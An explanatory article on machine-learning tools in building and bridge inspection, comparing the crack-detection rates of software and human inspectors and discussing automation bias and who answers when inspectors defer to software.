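# AI in building inspection and structural safety: how reliable the tools are, and who answers when inspectors defer to them

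## What inspectors and engineers decide, and what the software does

Structural safety is the branch of civil engineering concerned with keeping buildings, bridges and other structures standing under their own weight, traffic, wind and earthquakes, even as corrosion and fatigue gradually weaken them. Its everyday work is inspection, in which people with a recognised qualification examine a structure at set times, record its defects and judge whether it is still fit to use. Over the past decade, engineers and inspectors have begun using software built on machine learning, which is fitted to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These programs mark cracks in photographs, estimate loads, compare designs with building codes and raise alerts from cameras on construction sites. A qualified person still has to judge the results and sign for them.

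### The decisions in the life of a bridge

The designer of a road bridge, usually a licensed engineer, chooses its form, calculates the loads it must carry and sizes each member so that its strength exceeds the demand on it by the margin in the design code. A second engineer then checks the design. On a small job, this may be a colleague who reads through the calculations. For large or unusual structures, some countries require an engineer from another firm to make a separate calculation from the drawings. Only the separate calculation comes close to an independent check, meaning a second judgement made without seeing the first, so that the two do not share mistakes. An engineer who reads someone else's calculations easily adopts the assumptions behind them.

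During construction, the contractor's engineers run the work, and a site inspector or resident engineer, acting for the owner or the designer, checks that the bridge matches the drawings. They inspect the welds, the bolts, and the reinforcement before concrete covers it, review the strength test results, and can delay a concrete pour. Much of what they inspect will be hidden once the bridge is finished.

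In the United States, inspection duties for bridges open to traffic are set out in the Federal Highway Administration's *Bridges, Structures, and Hydraulics*, the part of the federal regulations that contains the National Bridge Inspection Standards. An initial inspection within three months of opening records the bridge's baseline condition. Routine inspections follow at least every 24 months for most bridges and every 12 months where a main component is in serious condition, but some bridges in good condition can go 48 months or longer between inspections. A certified team leader must be at the bridge and take part throughout these inspections. The team leader does not have to be an engineer, because five years of inspection experience and an approved training course are enough to qualify.

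How close the inspector gets depends on the kind of inspection. In a routine inspection, inspectors observe and measure the whole bridge as needed to establish its condition and find changes since the last inspection. They can do much of this from the deck or the ground. In a hands-on inspection, the inspector examines a member from within arm's length, by eye and sometimes with instruments. The rule requires a hands-on inspection of any steel member in tension whose failure could bring down part or all of the bridge because nothing else would take over its load. An ordinary camera drone can fly close to such a member, but it cannot scrape off rust or tap concrete to hear whether it sounds hollow.

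After the inspection, a registered professional engineer performs or directly supervises the load rating, a calculation of the traffic load that the bridge can safely carry in its present state. If legal trucks exceed that load, the bridge's owner has 30 days to put up weight-limit signs. If the bridge can carry less than three tons, the owner must close it. The Federal Highway Administration calls a deficiency that needs immediate action a critical finding, and the most serious of these on the national highway network must be reported to the agency within 24 hours. Someone other than the author must also review reports and calculations. This is a safeguard but not necessarily an independent check, because the reviewer may already have seen the first result.

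Building inspections follow the same stages under different rules. The broadcaster CNA's *From cracks to corrosion* describes the system in Singapore, where engineers inspect the structure of non-residential buildings every five years and of most residential ones every ten. Buildings more than 20 years old and taller than 13 metres also need a façade inspection every seven years. The owner appoints a "competent person", a qualified professional who may send a façade inspector but must keep direct control of the work. The competent person surveys the whole façade by eye and camera, and suspect spots are then checked up close from ropes or lifts. Under guidance from the regulator, the Building and Construction Authority's *Periodic Facade Inspection (PFI)*, a competent person who identifies an unsafe defect must notify the Commissioner of Building Control immediately and work with the owner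 to protect the public. For other defects, the competent person lists the severity and recommends a repair, which the owner must carry out.

Since May 2025, accredited firms have been allowed to do the visual survey by drone, under BCA's *Use of Accredited Drone Service Providers for Periodic Façade Inspections* (2025). Engineers also compare the building with its approved plans to find additions that nobody applied for, which they can't do from photographs of the walls alone. In January 2025, a mezzanine floor and storage racks collapsed in a Singapore warehouse unit and trapped three people. CNA reports that the regulator had received no application for the mezzanine.

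### Four families of tool

Defect detectors use a neural network, a program whose many adjustable numbers are tuned on examples, to analyse photographs. Some return a score for the whole picture, such as 0.87 for "crack". Others draw a box around the suspect patch, with a label and a score, or mark the individual pixels that belong to the defect, which produces a mask. Inspectors can use a score to sort pictures and a box to direct a rope team to the right spot, but to estimate a crack's length and width they need a mask and the width of wall each pixel covers.

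Image resolution further limits what the software can detect. For defects that drones photograph, BCA asks engineers to supply original images at 0.15 centimetres per pixel or finer. At 0.15 centimetres per pixel, a crack 0.2 millimetres wide spans about an eighth of a pixel. The boxes and masks that the software draws around defects also don't show what caused them. An engineer told CNA that peeling paint is quite normal on cement plaster, but that the problem sometimes goes deeper than the paint and it takes a qualified inspector to tell the difference.

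Load predictors give numerical estimates of what will act on a structure, such as the wind pressure on a tower. Response predictors estimate how the structure will react, such as how far a beam will sag or what strain a sensor should record on a hot afternoon. Engineers have long computed responses by finite-element analysis, which divides the structure into small pieces and solves the equations of mechanics for all of them together. A learned predictor, fitted to many earlier simulations or to sensor readings, can skip most of that work and answer in a fraction of the time. Unless developers build the mechanics into the predictor, its answers may violate them, and it may return a plausible-looking number even for a structure unlike any of the examples it was fitted to. Bridge owners can also use such predictors for monitoring, with an alarm when the measured strain drifts from the predicted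 strain.

Design and code-checking software compares a design with written rules. In rule-based software, programmers translate clauses of the building code into explicit tests, such as whether the spacing between steel bars in a slab exceeds a stated maximum, and the program applies these tests to a digital model of the building. It lists each pass or failure with the clause it tested, so an engineer can trace any result to its rule. The program doesn't check clauses that nobody encoded, and a wrong dimension in the model can make it pass something that should fail.

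Language models check designs differently, by producing text about the rules. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, Samsami's 2026 preprint on how law and professional rules apply to such software, explains that a language model returns the most probable continuation of a passage without looking anything up. It can therefore give a fluent, confident-sounding account of a code provision that does not exist, and a wrong answer looks just like a right one. The standard remedy is retrieval, in which the software fetches the governing text and supplies it to the model along with the question. Samsami classes retrieval as an imperfect control that does not make the model itself reliable.

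Site-safety cameras use image recognition to detect hazards involving people and machines, such as a worker without a helmet or somebody too close to a moving excavator. The software sends an alert, typically with a time and a frame of video, and a site manager or safety officer decides whether to step in. A helmet alert does not show whether the props under a freshly poured slab will hold.

Contractors can now buy several of these functions as one product. Samsami works through a hypothetical bridge repair with five programs from a single supplier, including one that reviews specifications, one that assesses structural condition from images and one that forecasts cost and schedule. The records each program is allowed to change matter as well as its accuracy. If software can enter a condition score in the owner's asset register by itself, the score is no longer just advice, and the forecasting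 program may base its forecast on a mistaken score.

### Hits, misses and false calls

To train a defect detector, developers typically collect photographs in which people have outlined the defects, then adjust the program's internal numbers until its output comes close to those outlines. They then measure its performance on test data, which are outlined photographs that weren't used in training. If the test photographs show the same walls as the training ones, the test is too easy. The outlines are also human judgements, so if the person who drew them missed a crack, a program that marks the crack loses points for it.

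The detector gives each spot a score, so someone must choose a decision threshold, the score above which the software marks the spot. Marking a real defect is a hit, failing to mark one is a miss, and reporting a defect where there is none is a false call. All these terms apply to human inspectors too. The invented counts below compare the same detector at two thresholds on 1,000 patches of façade, 50 of which contain a real crack.

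| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False calls | Sound patches left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 855 |
| 0.3 | 46 | 4 | 190 | 760 |

At the lower threshold, the software finds six more cracks but makes 95 more false calls. The inspector must check 236 marks instead of 135, and the share that are real falls from about 30 per cent to just under 20. (Machine-learning papers call this share precision. They call the share of real defects that the software finds recall, here 80 per cent at the higher threshold and 92 at the lower.) The threshold largely determines the review load, which is the amount of output a person must check in the time available. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a miss could do. Missing a hairline crack in plaster may do no harm, but missing a loose panel above a pavement can kill someone. Counts like these also treat wide and narrow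 cracks alike, so engineers who test inspection methods plot the chance of a hit against defect size, as a probability-of-detection curve.

### When the inspector relies on the marks

An inspector may see a defect that the software misses. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it, makes that less likely. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on automated decision aids, Skitka names two kinds of error that can result from this bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links both to imperfect aids, and every defect detector is imperfect.

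An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, a drone photographs a tiled façade, and the software fails to flag a bulge on the ninth floor. The inspector opens only the flagged photographs and passes the wall, but would probably have noticed the bulge when reviewing the photographs without the software.

A commission error happens when a person acts on wrong software advice, either without checking it against other information or despite what that information shows. For example, the software might label a brown streak as minor surface staining. The inspector has the building's last report, which mentions corroding reinforcement at the same spot, but accepts the label and recommends a coat of paint. A commission error can also lead to unnecessary work, as when the software labels the shadow of a cable as a defect, the inspector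 accepts it, and the owner pays for scaffolding.

An inspector defers to the software when they take its output as the finding without judging the structure themselves. The software is often right, so an inspector who defers will often be right too, and in those cases their report looks the same as one from an inspector who studied every photograph.

### A signature on a wall that nobody examined

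Suppose an engineer has to report on the façade of a twenty-storey block. A drone firm delivers 6,000 photographs, and the software marks a possible defect in 240 of them. The engineer studies those 240, sends a façade inspector down on ropes to the thirty worst places, and signs a report on the condition of the whole façade. The software marked nothing on the north wall, so nobody looked closely at its photographs or went near it, and a year later a slab of render falls from it.

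The engineer must answer for the judgement that the north wall was sound, and under licensing rules such as the American doctrine of responsible charge must be able to explain the decisions in the work. But no person made that judgement. The software had only left the wall unmarked. The software company may reply that it sold an aid to inspection and left the decision to a qualified person. This creates an accountability gap, in which the person who must answer for a judgement did not make or test it, and the maker of the tool does not answer for it either. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI systems, describes the same problem in workplaces generally. Nobody can hold the software to account, so teams fall back on informal norms, which are least clear when something has gone wrong.

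In Singapore, the engineer in this story would have breached a written duty. BCA's accreditation scheme audits how well the drone firms' AI detects façade defects, but BCA separately requires the competent person to personally review all the photographs, images, readings and reports that the drone produces. Checking the north wall would therefore have been the engineer's responsibility, but the engineer would still have needed the time to do it. At ten seconds each, 6,000 photographs take nearly seventeen hours of unbroken attention, and *HAIF* points out that checking such output properly requires the same skilled people whose workload the organisation hoped to reduce.

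## How well human inspectors find known defects

Whether software that finds 80 per cent of the cracks in a bridge is performing well depends on how many a trained person would find. Researchers can measure this only on structures whose defects they already know, and they have run few such trials. *Studying the Reliability of Bridge Inspection* (Phares, Rolander and colleagues, 2000) traces the American inspection standards of 1971 to the collapse of the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River, which killed 46 people in 1967. The Federal Highway Administration published the first comprehensive study of how reliable those inspections were, *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges*, in 2001, thirty years after the standards.

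### How a detection trial works

To measure probability of detection (PoD), researchers make specimens with cracks of known length and mix them with sound ones. The sound ones should outnumber the cracked ones, because otherwise an inspector could score well by reporting a crack everywhere. Inspectors examine the specimens without knowing which are cracked, and the researchers record a hit or a miss for each crack. They count false calls separately, so a PoD curve doesn't show how many sound specimens an inspector reported as cracked.

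The hits and misses form a list of ones and zeros, each with a crack length beside it. Researchers turn the list into a smooth curve by logistic regression, and Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, set out the standard form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁a

Here a is the length of the crack, p is the chance of finding it, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of finding it. The logarithm of the odds can take any value, so the straight line on the right-hand side always gives a probability between 0 and 1. That probability follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against length. The fitting program finds the β₀ and β₁ that make the recorded hits and misses most probable. Some researchers use the logarithm of the length instead if that fits better.

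Engineers usually quote two points on the curve, a50 and a90, which are the crack lengths that inspectors find 50 and 90 per cent of the time. Careful trials also include a confidence band around the curve, which shows how far off a90 might be.

### The Purdue trial

The most thorough trial on steel bridges took place at Purdue University in Indiana. *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) describes an outdoor frame built like a two-span highway bridge, with short pieces of girder hanging about 7.6 metres above the ground. The pieces had enough welded and riveted details to represent three lines of girder, each about 120 metres long. Inspectors reached them from a lift that bounced as they moved, in the shade of a wooden deck and with cross braces in their way.

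The researchers grew most of the cracks by loading the steel repeatedly in a laboratory, and cut the ones at rivet holes with an electrically charged wire. The cracks were between 13 and 137 millimetres long. Thirty working inspectors took part: 16 from the Indiana and Illinois transportation departments, 12 from private firms and two from federal agencies. They all had the same instructions to treat every hanging piece as a member whose fracture could bring down the bridge, and to assume that any piece might be cracked.

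The first task imitated a routine inspection, with the inspectors walking underneath the frame. Eleven inspectors did it, and on average they found 4 per cent of the cracks. Nobody could have found them all, because the bottom flanges of the girders hid some from view. One inspector spent more than an hour and found five cracks, but also made 22 false calls. The researchers then dropped the task, having concluded that people on the ground could judge the general condition of the steel but could not find fatigue cracks in it.

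In the same session, the 11 inspectors also did a hands-on inspection of weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust and needs no paint. They found an average of 11 per cent of its 18 cracks. Six of them found none and the best found seven. The average is probably too low for real bridges, because rust slowly grew over the cracks in the motionless specimens, whereas traffic keeps a real crack moving and its surface fresh. The researchers stopped this task early too.

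All 30 inspectors did the main task, a hands-on inspection of 147 painted specimens with 70 cracks in total. It took just over four hours on average. The average inspector found 46 cracks, or 65 per cent. The best found 60 and the worst 22.

False calls varied even more, from 14 to 268 per inspector, with an average of 90. The researchers counted every "possible crack" on sound steel as a false call, since the owner would have to pay someone to go back and test it. Overall, only about one report in three pointed to a real crack. Campbell and colleagues found that inspectors who made more false calls did not tend to find more real cracks, as they would have if inspectors had differed only in how readily they reported a suspicious mark. Some inspectors were better at searching, or at telling a crack from a scratch in the paint.

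Experience did not explain the difference between inspectors. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra year of experience lowered the chance of finding a crack by about 0.2 percentage points. Twenty years would lower it by about four points, whereas the best and worst inspectors differed by 55. This is weak evidence that experience does harm, but it is a reason not to treat years of service as proof of skill at finding cracks. Most of the inspectors had seen very few real fatigue cracks in their careers, so they may have had little practice at finding them.

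Each extra minute of inspection raised the chance of detection by only about 0.06 percentage points, or nearly four points for an extra hour. In her dissertation, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, Campbell concludes that personal characteristics and the weather together explained only a small part of the variation. She also had people inspect the same specimens with the help of drones, four times in the field and 19 times at a desk, and their results again varied widely.

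### What the fitted curve says about crack length

Each of the 30 inspectors had 70 chances to find a crack, which gave the researchers 2,100 hits and misses. With the length a in millimetres, Kompanets and colleagues give the Purdue curve as:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −0.498 + 0.0194a

At the crack length that inspectors detect 50 per cent of the time, the odds of detection are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so a50 = 0.498 / 0.0194, or about 26 millimetres. At the length they detect 90 per cent of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and their logarithm is 2.197, so a90 = (2.197 + 0.498) / 0.0194, or about 139 millimetres, which is slightly longer than the longest crack in the trial. The table below gives other points from the same equation.

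| Crack length (mm) | Chance that an inspector finds it |
|---|---|
| 13 | 44% |
| 26 | 50% |
| 50 | 62% |
| 75 | 72% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 139 | 90% |

The curve fits the recorded results well at both ends. Inspectors found 46 per cent of the cracks between half an inch and an inch long (13 to 25 millimetres) and 91 per cent of those between 5 and 5½ inches (127 to 140 millimetres). The curve can't be extended to smaller cracks, because its equation still gives a 38 per cent chance of detection at a length of zero.

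Engineers use curves like this to estimate what an inspection may have missed. Suppose a joint has a 10 per cent chance of having a 50-millimetre crack, and an inspector examines it and reports nothing. The inspector would miss such a crack 38 per cent of the time. Ignoring false calls, the chance that the joint is cracked falls from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. The clean report is useful evidence, but an engineer who treats it as proof that the joint is sound will overestimate the bridge's safety.

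The curve has several weaknesses as a baseline. The inspectors varied so much that Campbell and colleagues could not put a 95 per cent confidence bound on the 90 per cent length. Three inspectors were no better at finding long cracks than short ones. Excluding them reduces the 90 per cent length from 5½ inches to 4½ (about 114 millimetres) but leaves the 50 per cent length at one inch.

The curve also mixes different kinds of crack. Inspectors found cracks at rivet holes about 16 percentage points more often than the other two kinds, regardless of length, and these made up 17 of the 24 shortest cracks. They therefore raise the detection rate for short cracks considerably, and an inspector looking for a 26-millimetre crack beside a weld probably has less than an even chance of finding it.

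All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks, and length does not explain why. One of these cracks was 83 millimetres long and ran along the edge of a weld. According to the detection curve, each inspector had about a 75 per cent chance of finding a crack of that length, so 30 misses should practically never happen if the inspectors' chances were independent. Something about the crack or its position must have hidden it from everyone. A second inspector would therefore find some of the cracks the first one missed, but fewer than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

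A recommendation from DNV GL, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and offshore structures, contains another curve for visual inspection, based partly on data and partly on expert opinion. Kompanets and colleagues, who judge their crack-finding software against both this curve and the Purdue curve, describe the DNV GL curve as the accepted standard in the field. It gives inspectors a 50 per cent chance of finding a crack 37 millimetres long and a 90 per cent chance at 372 millimetres, more than two and a half times the Purdue length for 90 per cent. Software could therefore outperform human inspectors on long cracks by the DNV GL curve but not by the Purdue curve.

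### How far inspectors' ratings differ

Bridge inspectors in the United States look for cracks and also give each main part of a bridge a condition rating from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). The Federal Highway Administration tested how well they do both in its 2001 study. Forty-nine inspectors from 25 state agencies performed ten tasks on seven bridges, with the same information, instructions and tools. The researchers also tested the inspectors' eyesight, gave them questionnaires and watched them work.

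Inspectors gave the same part of the same bridge up to five different ratings. The agency predicted that 68 per cent of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95 per cent within two. A single point can decide whether a component is classed as in serious condition, and therefore how soon inspectors must return. The ratings also help determine which bridges qualify for federal money.

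Results were worse for in-depth inspection, a closer examination meant to find defects that a routine visit would miss. The agency concluded that inspectors relying on their eyes alone were unlikely to detect the specific defects such an inspection is meant to find, and might find nothing more than a routine inspection would. Inspectors who worked more thoroughly on one of the tasks were generally more likely to find cracks in welds. Time spent, comfort with heights and the use of a flashlight may also have mattered. The agency's overall summary gives no detection rate to compare with Purdue's 65 per cent, but both trials indicate that inspectors need to get close to the steel to find small cracks, and that even then they often miss them.

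Professionals can also disagree about a defect after it has been found. Campbell had five inspectors measure a badly corroded steel member from a truss bridge, and four engineers calculate its load rating. The inspectors recorded the remaining thickness of the steel in different ways, and the engineers interpreted the reports and applied the code differently. The study shows that this variation exists, but it included too few people to show how common it is. Even a perfect crack detector would leave some of this disagreement in place.

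### Where people look

Two smaller studies help explain why some people find more than others. For *Experimental Study on Inspector Attributes Influencing Crack Detection* (2025), Takeya, Watanabe and colleagues drew seven cracks in red pencil on a steel footbridge in Tokyo. Each participant wore eye-tracking glasses and had up to 20 minutes to find them. The participants ranged from railway researchers to students who had never inspected a bridge, and they found between two and seven cracks each. One of the two who found all seven was a student, while two of the three inspectors who usually did general inspections found only two.

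The railway researchers mostly looked for joints where they expected fatigue. Other people often came across a crack by chance, or found one and then checked similar joints. Only about 15 people took part and the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the student's perfect score is weak evidence about students in general. The scores also didn't account for false calls, so someone who pointed at every joint could have scored full marks. Still, the result matches Purdue's finding on experience, and it suggests that inspectors could learn which joints to check and why.

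Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the reliability of defects located by bridge inspectors*, studied search patterns in a computer game. Playing as inspectors, 96 graduate students clicked through a digital bridge of 612 elements to look for ten defects, using colours that showed the calculated stress. The stronger players moved between matching parts of different spans, following the way the bridge carries load, while the weaker ones seemed to search at random.

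On average the students found 83 per cent of the defects, though the rate for individual defects ranged from 57 to 98 per cent. Their agreement about which elements were defective was only fair, with a kappa of 0.343 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). When the researchers gave more weight to students who searched like the strong players, the group's detection rate rose to 91 per cent and kappa to 0.468, although the paper's conclusion gives kappa as 0.69. These numbers are not detection rates for working inspectors, because the players were students and had a coloured stress map to show them where to look, which real steel does not provide.

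### What staged trials leave out

The Purdue trial had 70 cracks among 147 painted specimens, but an inspector on real bridges may go months without seeing one. If the average Purdue inspector examined 147 similar parts with only one crack among them and reported marks just as readily, the inspector would make around 90 or more false calls and find at most one crack. Owners wouldn't keep paying to follow up so many false reports, so working inspectors probably learn to report only what looks convincing, and miss more cracks as a result. They may also become less attentive because cracks are so rare. These trials can't measure either effect, because the researchers needed many cracks to fit a curve.

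The Purdue inspectors also worked without commercial pressure. They had no other bridge to reach that afternoon and no client waiting for a fixed-price report. The Federal Highway Administration found that inspectors' routine results were related to how rushed they felt, and extra time helped slightly at Purdue, which also suggests that inspectors detect fewer cracks when they hurry. Neither result shows how many cracks an inspector would miss on a tight contract.

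Being watched may also change how inspectors work. Takeya and colleagues told participants that nobody would evaluate their performance, but some still felt pressure from the cameras, which the researchers think made inspections longer. Campbell and colleagues accept that observation may have changed how inspectors documented their findings. Inspectors also have good reason to keep looking when they know that someone has hidden cracks for them to find.

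All three differences suggest that inspectors do worse at work than in trials. Other differences suggest that they do better. On a real bridge, an inspector may have the last report, know which members carry the most load, and see fresh rust bleeding from a crack. Inspectors at Purdue were instructed not to infer the stress in a specimen from its position, which removed one of these clues. The 65 per cent average is therefore a reasonable estimate of what trained people can do in a trial, but it could be too high or too low for ordinary inspections.

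Campbell and colleagues recommend that inspectors pass a practical test on known cracks before they qualify. One pass mark they suggest for discussion is 70 per cent, or 49 out of 70 cracks. The average inspector in their trial found 46, which would have been a fail.

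## How well software finds defects in images

Developers of crack-detection software rarely report the chance of finding a crack of a given length, which is what the Purdue researchers measured. They usually publish scores that give equal weight to every outlined defect, or to every pixel of it. A program can score above 97 per cent on one of these measures and still miss most of the cracks on a real bridge pier. A 2026 study of steel bridges does plot the chance of detection against crack length, which allows a rough comparison with human inspectors.

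### What the usual scores measure

A program can reach a high recall (the share of real defects found) by marking everything, or a high precision (the share of marks that are real) by marking only the most obvious crack. Researchers therefore often combine the two in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 treats a miss and a false call as equally bad. The hypothetical façade detector described earlier finds six more cracks at the lower threshold, but its F1 is 32 per cent there and 43 per cent at the higher threshold. A developer tuning the software for the best F1 would choose the higher threshold, but an engineer worried about loose panels above a pavement might prefer the lower one.

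To count a hit, researchers must also decide whether a mark is in the right place. They usually measure overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area that the mark and the outline share divided by the total area they cover. A small shift lowers the IoU more for thin objects than for wide ones. If a crack is three pixels wide and the software draws a mark of the same width one pixel to the side, the two share two columns of pixels and cover four in total, so the IoU is 50 per cent. The same shift on a patch of broken concrete 300 pixels wide gives an IoU of 99 per cent, though an inspector would find either defect from its mark.

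Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes a program's performance across all thresholds. Researchers lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve, which is the average precision for one type of defect. They then average this over all types. mAP is useful for comparing programs, but an inspector works with one threshold and needs to know how many misses and false calls to expect at that setting.

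### A score of 98 per cent

Zuo, Almutairi and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Dual-Module YOLOv8 Algorithm for Building Crack Detection*, report some of the highest scores of this kind. They gathered 9,214 photographs of cracks from websites, public datasets, drones and other cameras. They picked 5,000 at random, trained their program on four-fifths and tested it on the rest. The program uses YOLOv8, which finds objects and draws boxes around them in a single pass. It combines this with a component that relates distant parts of a picture, to help it follow long, thin cracks. The program achieved 98.17 per cent accuracy, 99.02 per cent recall and an F1 score of 98.34 per cent, and took about 20 milliseconds per photograph.

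A recall of 99 per cent means that the program missed about one outlined crack in a hundred. The figure doesn't show how long or wide the missed cracks were. They could be a random sample, or all hairline cracks that the program can barely detect. Thin cracks may be more likely to be missed, because the program by default shrinks each photograph to 640 by 640 pixels. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, a crack two pixels across would shrink to about a third of a pixel.

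Accuracy also depends on the type of crack. Zuo and colleagues report an average precision above 99 per cent for horizontal and vertical cracks but lower values for diagonal and irregular ones, which they attribute to a shortage of training examples for rare patterns such as mesh cracking. A diagonal crack near the support of a concrete beam can be a sign of shear, which may break the beam with little warning. AZoBuild, a trade news site, gives the mean average precision for all types together as 97.14 per cent, which doesn't show that the program does worse on diagonal cracks.

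The photographs also differ from those of an ordinary inspection, because the researchers collected pictures of cracks and most walls have none. Suppose a program finds every crack but also marks something on 2 per cent of photographs of sound wall. These false alarms would hardly appear in a test where every photograph shows a crack. But if only 30 of 6,000 façade photographs showed a crack, the program would also mark about 119 photographs of sound wall, and only about one in five marked photographs would show a real crack.

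The paper's description of the dataset doesn't mention any step to prevent photographs of the same wall from appearing in both the training and test sets, so the test may have been too easy. The researchers' detection tests compared the program only with other programs, although AZoBuild introduces it as faster and more accurate than humans.

### An earlier test on a bridge pier

In *Asesment of State-of-the-Art Methods for Bridge Inspection*, Wójcik and Żarski (2020) tested a published crack detector on a structure it had not been trained on. They chose a pier with two badly cracked concrete columns, where most cracks were less than 0.2 millimetres wide. One person took 969 photographs covering just over 11 square metres, from 20 to 30 centimetres away, in an hour and forty minutes. The researchers combined these into a single image of each surface at 10 pixels per millimetre and marked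 the cracks by hand.

They then ran DeepCrack, a neural network whose developers had reported an accuracy above 97 per cent. The usual threshold with two classes, crack and background, is 50 per cent, but the researchers had to lower it to 6 per cent before the program marked any cracks.

Its accuracy on the pier was 97.5 per cent, about as good as in its developers' own tests, but its recall was 6.8 per cent and its precision 2.8 per cent. It marked nearly every surface irregularity, including ordinary pores in the concrete, and missed most of the thin cracks.

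DeepCrack's accuracy is high because crack pixels made up only 0.7 per cent of the image. A program that marked no pixels as cracks would have scored 99.3 per cent, higher than DeepCrack.

Scoring by pixel probably makes the result look somewhat worse than it was. At 10 pixels per millimetre, a 0.2-millimetre crack is two pixels wide, so a mark two pixels off counts as both a complete miss and a false detection. But the researchers' pictures also show cracks with no mark anywhere near them. The test covered one pier and one program, now several years old, so it is weak evidence of current software's detection rate. It does show why accuracy is the wrong measure for cracks, and how badly a program can fail on surfaces unlike those in its training pictures.

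### From bridge photographs to a detection curve

Kompanets and colleagues set out to evaluate software the way engineers evaluate inspectors. They started with 6,163 photographs that inspectors had taken over the years on routine visits to steel bridges, from half a metre to five metres away. The photographs include dirt, oil stains and insects, and the steel is blue, brown, white or black.

The researchers needed cracks of known length to fit a curve. Inspectors sometimes mark the ends of a crack on the steel and write its length beside it, and the researchers found 239 photographs with readable lengths. They kept these out of training and used most of the other photographs to train a network that draws boxes around suspected cracks and gives each box a score between 0 and 1.

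The rule for counting a hit was generous. A box counted if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 20 per cent, if it covered at least 80 per cent of the true box, or if at least 80 per cent of it lay inside the true box. A small box on one end of a long crack would therefore count, which is enough to send an inspector to the right joint but not to measure the crack.

The researchers set the threshold at 0.01, because a missed crack can endanger a bridge while a person can dismiss a false call. At this setting, the software missed 10 per cent of the cracks and made false calls in 20 per cent of the images. They then fitted the same kind of curve as for human inspectors, but with the natural logarithm of the crack length a, in millimetres:

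log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.890 + 0.858 ln(a)

The software has an even chance of finding a crack about 9 millimetres long (ln(a) = 1.890 / 0.858, where a is the length in millimetres) and a 90 per cent chance of finding one about 117 millimetres long. The table compares the software's detection curve with the two for human inspectors.

| Crack length (mm) | Software | Purdue inspectors | DNV GL curve |
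|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 71% | 50% | 42% |
| 50 | 81% | 62% | 57% |
| 100 | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 150 | 92% | 92% | 79% |
| 300 | 95% | 99% or more | 88% |

On cracks shorter than about 150 millimetres, the software does better than both human curves. On longer ones, it does worse than the Purdue curve but better than the DNV GL one. The Purdue trial had no cracks longer than 137 millimetres, though, so that curve's value at 300 millimetres is an extrapolation. Kompanets and colleagues acknowledge this. They also suggest that software might really do worse on long cracks, because a photograph of one has to include a lot of the surrounding structure, and the network may class the crack as background.

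The researchers also simulated inspections of bridges with different mixes of cracks, and added up the length of crack each method would miss. For cracks of widely varying length, averaging 37 millimetres, the software missed 20 per cent of the total length, against 34 per cent on the Purdue curve and 43 per cent on the DNV GL curve. When the average was 372 millimetres, the software missed 3.7 per cent, against 1.7 per cent on the Purdue curve and 9.2 per cent on the DNV GL curve. On these figures, the software's advantage is finding cracks while they are still short, when an owner has the most time to repair them.

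### Distance and resolution

These detection rates mix close and distant photographs. Kompanets and colleagues therefore added the resolution r, in pixels per millimetre of steel:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −3.446 + 0.881 ln(a) + 1.058 ln(r)

Resolution depends on the camera and its distance from the surface. If each pixel covers an angle θ, in radians, and the camera is d millimetres away, then r = 1 / (θd). The researchers' example for a drone camera is 0.000125 radians per pixel. The table applies both equations to a crack 50 millimetres long, which the average Purdue inspector would find 62 per cent of the time.

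| Pixels per millimetre | Distance with this camera | Chance of finding a 50 mm crack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 m | 32% |
| 1.5 | 5.3 m | 61% |
| 3 | 2.7 m | 76% |
| 17 | 0.5 m | 95% |

The researchers conclude that the software needs more than 3 pixels per millimetre to outperform conventional inspection, which they say means flying within about three metres of the steel. They also claim that under roughly these conditions the software does better for all crack lengths, but this does not hold in their own simulation. When cracks were closely grouped around 372 millimetres, the software at 3 pixels per millimetre missed 5 per cent of the crack length, compared with 0.3 per cent on the Purdue curve.

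A better camera may not make up for flying further away, because the software shrinks every image until its longer side is 1,500 pixels. If a photograph is 4,500 pixels wide and has 3 pixels per millimetre, the network analyses it at 1 pixel per millimetre. A camera with more pixels but the same field of view would produce an almost identical picture after shrinking. The paper doesn't test this, but the software's design suggests that operators should fly closer, zoom in or cut large photographs into tiles.

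Singapore's limit for drone images of façade defects, 0.15 centimetres per pixel, equals 0.67 pixels per millimetre. At that resolution, the equation gives a 39 per cent chance of finding a 50-millimetre crack. The equation describes fatigue cracks in steel, so it can't give a detection rate for façades, but an image that meets Singapore's limit may still be too coarse for a crack detector. The Bridge Engineering Center's *Automated Assessment of Defects in Bridge Structures* (2025), a study for the Iowa Department of Transportation, also found that flying drones closer helped its program detect smaller defects.

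### How far the comparison with inspectors holds

All the photographs came from conventional inspections, and the 239 test images show cracks that an inspector had found, marked and measured, so cracks that inspectors missed may be absent. The paper doesn't estimate how much this affects the measured detection rate, but a hypothetical example shows that the effect could be large. Suppose a bridge has 100 cracks, inspectors find 65 of them (the Purdue average), and the software finds 90 per cent of those 65. If it also finds 90 per cent of the 35 that inspectors missed, its true detection rate is 90 per cent. If it finds only 30 per cent of them, because cracks that people overlook are also hard for software to detect, its true rate is 69 per cent, barely better than the inspectors' 65 per cent.

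For the same reason, the test can't show whether the software would find cracks that people miss. Kompanets and colleagues' curve would look the same if the software had found nothing new. They conclude that the two methods work best together, which may be right, and they cite a case study of concrete bridge piers in which software found cracks that the inspector had overlooked.

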